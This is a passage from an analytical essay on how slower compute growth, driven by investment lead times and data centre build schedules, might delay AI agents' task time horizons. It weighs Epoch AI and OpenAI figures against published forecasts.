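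The table shows how fast horizons would grow as these sources run out. The third column uses the exponent of 0.89 calculated earlier from 2019–2025 data. The last column assumes the more recent ratio of horizon growth to compute growth persists, in which horizons double every 3.6 months when compute grows fourfold a year.

| What still grows | Yearly growth in compute | Horizon doubling time, 2019–2025 ratio | Horizon doubling time, recent ratio |
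|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, chip quality and developers' share | 4-fold | 6.7 months | 3.6 months |
| Spending and chip quality | 2.5-fold | 10 months | 5.4 months |
| Chip quality alone | 1.5-fold | 23 months | 12 months |

The last column is probably optimistic, because some of the recent speed-up may have come from a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning.

### Do bigger projects take longer?

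In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow even if investors stayed enthusiastic. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors prefer to spend in smaller steps and check the returns before going further. Each step also takes longer than the last because the project is bigger.

| Investment by one developer | What it has to do | Lead time |
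|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Lead times in this table rise by about a year for every tenfold increase in investment. OpenAI had roughly $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030, but with longer lead times the projected date moves to about 2035. The estimated delay is five years because the waits accumulate from one round of investment to the next. Adding a single year per tenfold increase would give a delay of only about two years.

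So far, investors have not waited as long to see returns as the argument assumed. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 figure. Anthropic's lenders committed money long before they could see what the new data centres would earn. Edelman and Ho had allowed for this, noting that investors might find ways to judge returns before deployment.

Construction has also gone faster than expected in at least one case. Edelman and Ho cited Meta's Hyperion data centre as having a lead time of four to five years and being due in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects it in about January 2028, roughly three years after the site first appears in Epoch's data.

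The data on the largest sites are more favourable to the argument. Between August 2024 and mid-2026, the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre doubled about every seven months. But Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when several giant projects should return growth to that trend.

| Site | Expected date | Computing power, in Nvidia H100 chips |
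|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | July 2026 | 1.1 million |
| Google's Goodnight | October 2027 | 2.0 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 2027 | 3.5 million |
| Meta Hyperion | January 2028 | 3.7 million |

By our calculation, Hyperion would not quite restore the old trend, because it would have about 70% of the computing power that the trend implies for January 2028. From Colossus 2 to Hyperion, computing power would double every ten months, and large projects are more likely to be late than early. This growth would be a real slowdown, but developers can spread their work across several sites, so their total compute may grow faster than the compute at their largest site.

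I think the physical part of the lead-time argument still holds, but the part about cautious investors has held up poorly. The October sell-off could change that.

### The forecasts under slower growth

Whitfill and colleagues estimated in late 2025 how a slowdown in compute growth would affect time horizons. They used OpenAI's own spending projections, which The Information had reported that September, and assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028, then more slowly. After 2030, it keeps growing at the rate projected for 2029–2030.

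A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the old trend implies. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives two years later, or seven years later if extra compute brings diminishing returns.

The delays differ because a slowdown affects only the growth after it begins. We can reproduce the pattern with a simple example in which horizons double every seven months before the slowdown and every 21 months after it. We assume a working week of 40 hours, a working month of 167 hours, and an 80% horizon one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon. We chose the size and date of the slowdown to match the published delays.

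| Milestone | Growth still needed when the slowdown starts, at the old rate | Time it now takes | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week at 50% | 10 months | 30 months | 1.7 years |
| One month at 50% | 24 months | 72 months | 4 years |
| One month at 80% | 40 months | 120 months | 6.7 years |

A one-month task is about two doublings beyond a one-week task, and requiring 80% reliability adds more than two doublings. All of these doublings fall in the slow period, when each takes 14 months longer than before.

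Diminishing returns add to the delay because developers would face the most expensive doublings just as their compute was growing most slowly.

### How the forecasts have fared

Horizons are already well ahead of the trend Whitfill and colleagues started from. If they had doubled every seven months from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, they would have reached about 16 hours by November 2026, but public models reached 27.

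A one-month horizon is about 2.6 doublings above 27 hours. It would arrive around September 2027 at the recent pace, or in mid-2028 if growth returned to the old one. Even if the doubling time had jumped to 21 months in November 2026, it would arrive in mid-2031, two years before the slowdown forecast's date of 2033. That forecast therefore looks too late, though measurements of horizons this long are rough. If the true horizon were half of 27 hours, the same sudden slowdown would put the one-month horizon in early 2033.

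High reliability on real work is further away. In October, OpenAI's agents had an implied 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on research tasks. Reaching one month would take more than nine doublings. At the old pace, only about two of those would happen before 2028, so a slowdown in 2028 could still cause a long delay.

In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A July presentation put the figure at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Stan notes that the second figure includes infrastructure, so part of the increase may come from a change in definition.

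A larger spending total doesn't rule out a slowdown, because the model depends on growth rates. Suppose OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and raises spending by the same percentage every year through 2030. To spend $600 billion in total, it would need to raise spending by about 45% a year, and to spend $856 billion, by about 65%. If computing power per dollar rises 49% a year, OpenAI's compute would grow 2.2-fold a year under the smaller plan and 2.5-fold under the larger one. Both rates are slower than the past growth of three- to fourfold a year. If the 2019–2025 ratio held, horizons would double every 12 months under the smaller plan and every 10 months under the larger one.

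The larger plan also depends on revenue from customers. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) says OpenAI expects revenue to grow from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Even so, the company is on track to use up by 2028 the $122 billion it raised in March. If revenue falls short, the slowdown could come sooner and be sharper than the plan implies.

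The forecast starts from a seven-month doubling time for horizons and OpenAI's September 2025 spending plan, both of which are already out of date. Its central claim, that halving compute growth halves horizon growth, hasn't been tested because leading developers' compute growth has not yet slowed much.

### Why a slowdown might matter less

Chips keep working after a company buys them, so its compute can keep growing quickly for a while even when spending is flat. If a developer's total computing power has been growing 2.5-fold a year, 60% of it comes from chips added in the past year. Suppose the developer then spends the same amount on chips every year, chips improve by 49% a year and it retires none of the old ones. Its compute grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. This is one reason Epoch AI expects no sudden "wall" even if leading developers'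 compute growth slows around 2029.

Developers can also get more work from the chips they have. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. If customer demand stayed the same, developers could move some chips to research. But demand for AI output is now growing much faster than supply, so developers are more likely to use the gain to serve customers.

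Some projects may have shorter lead times than those in the table. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was more typical. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and governments could speed up construction if they considered it urgent enough. Edelman and Ho thought such measures might halve the effect of scale on lead times, but didn't expect them to prevent a slowdown.

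The strongest reason for doubt is that horizons have recently grown faster than the fitted relation with compute predicts. Better training methods and AI research assistants could keep them growing quickly for some time after compute growth slows, though both also need compute.
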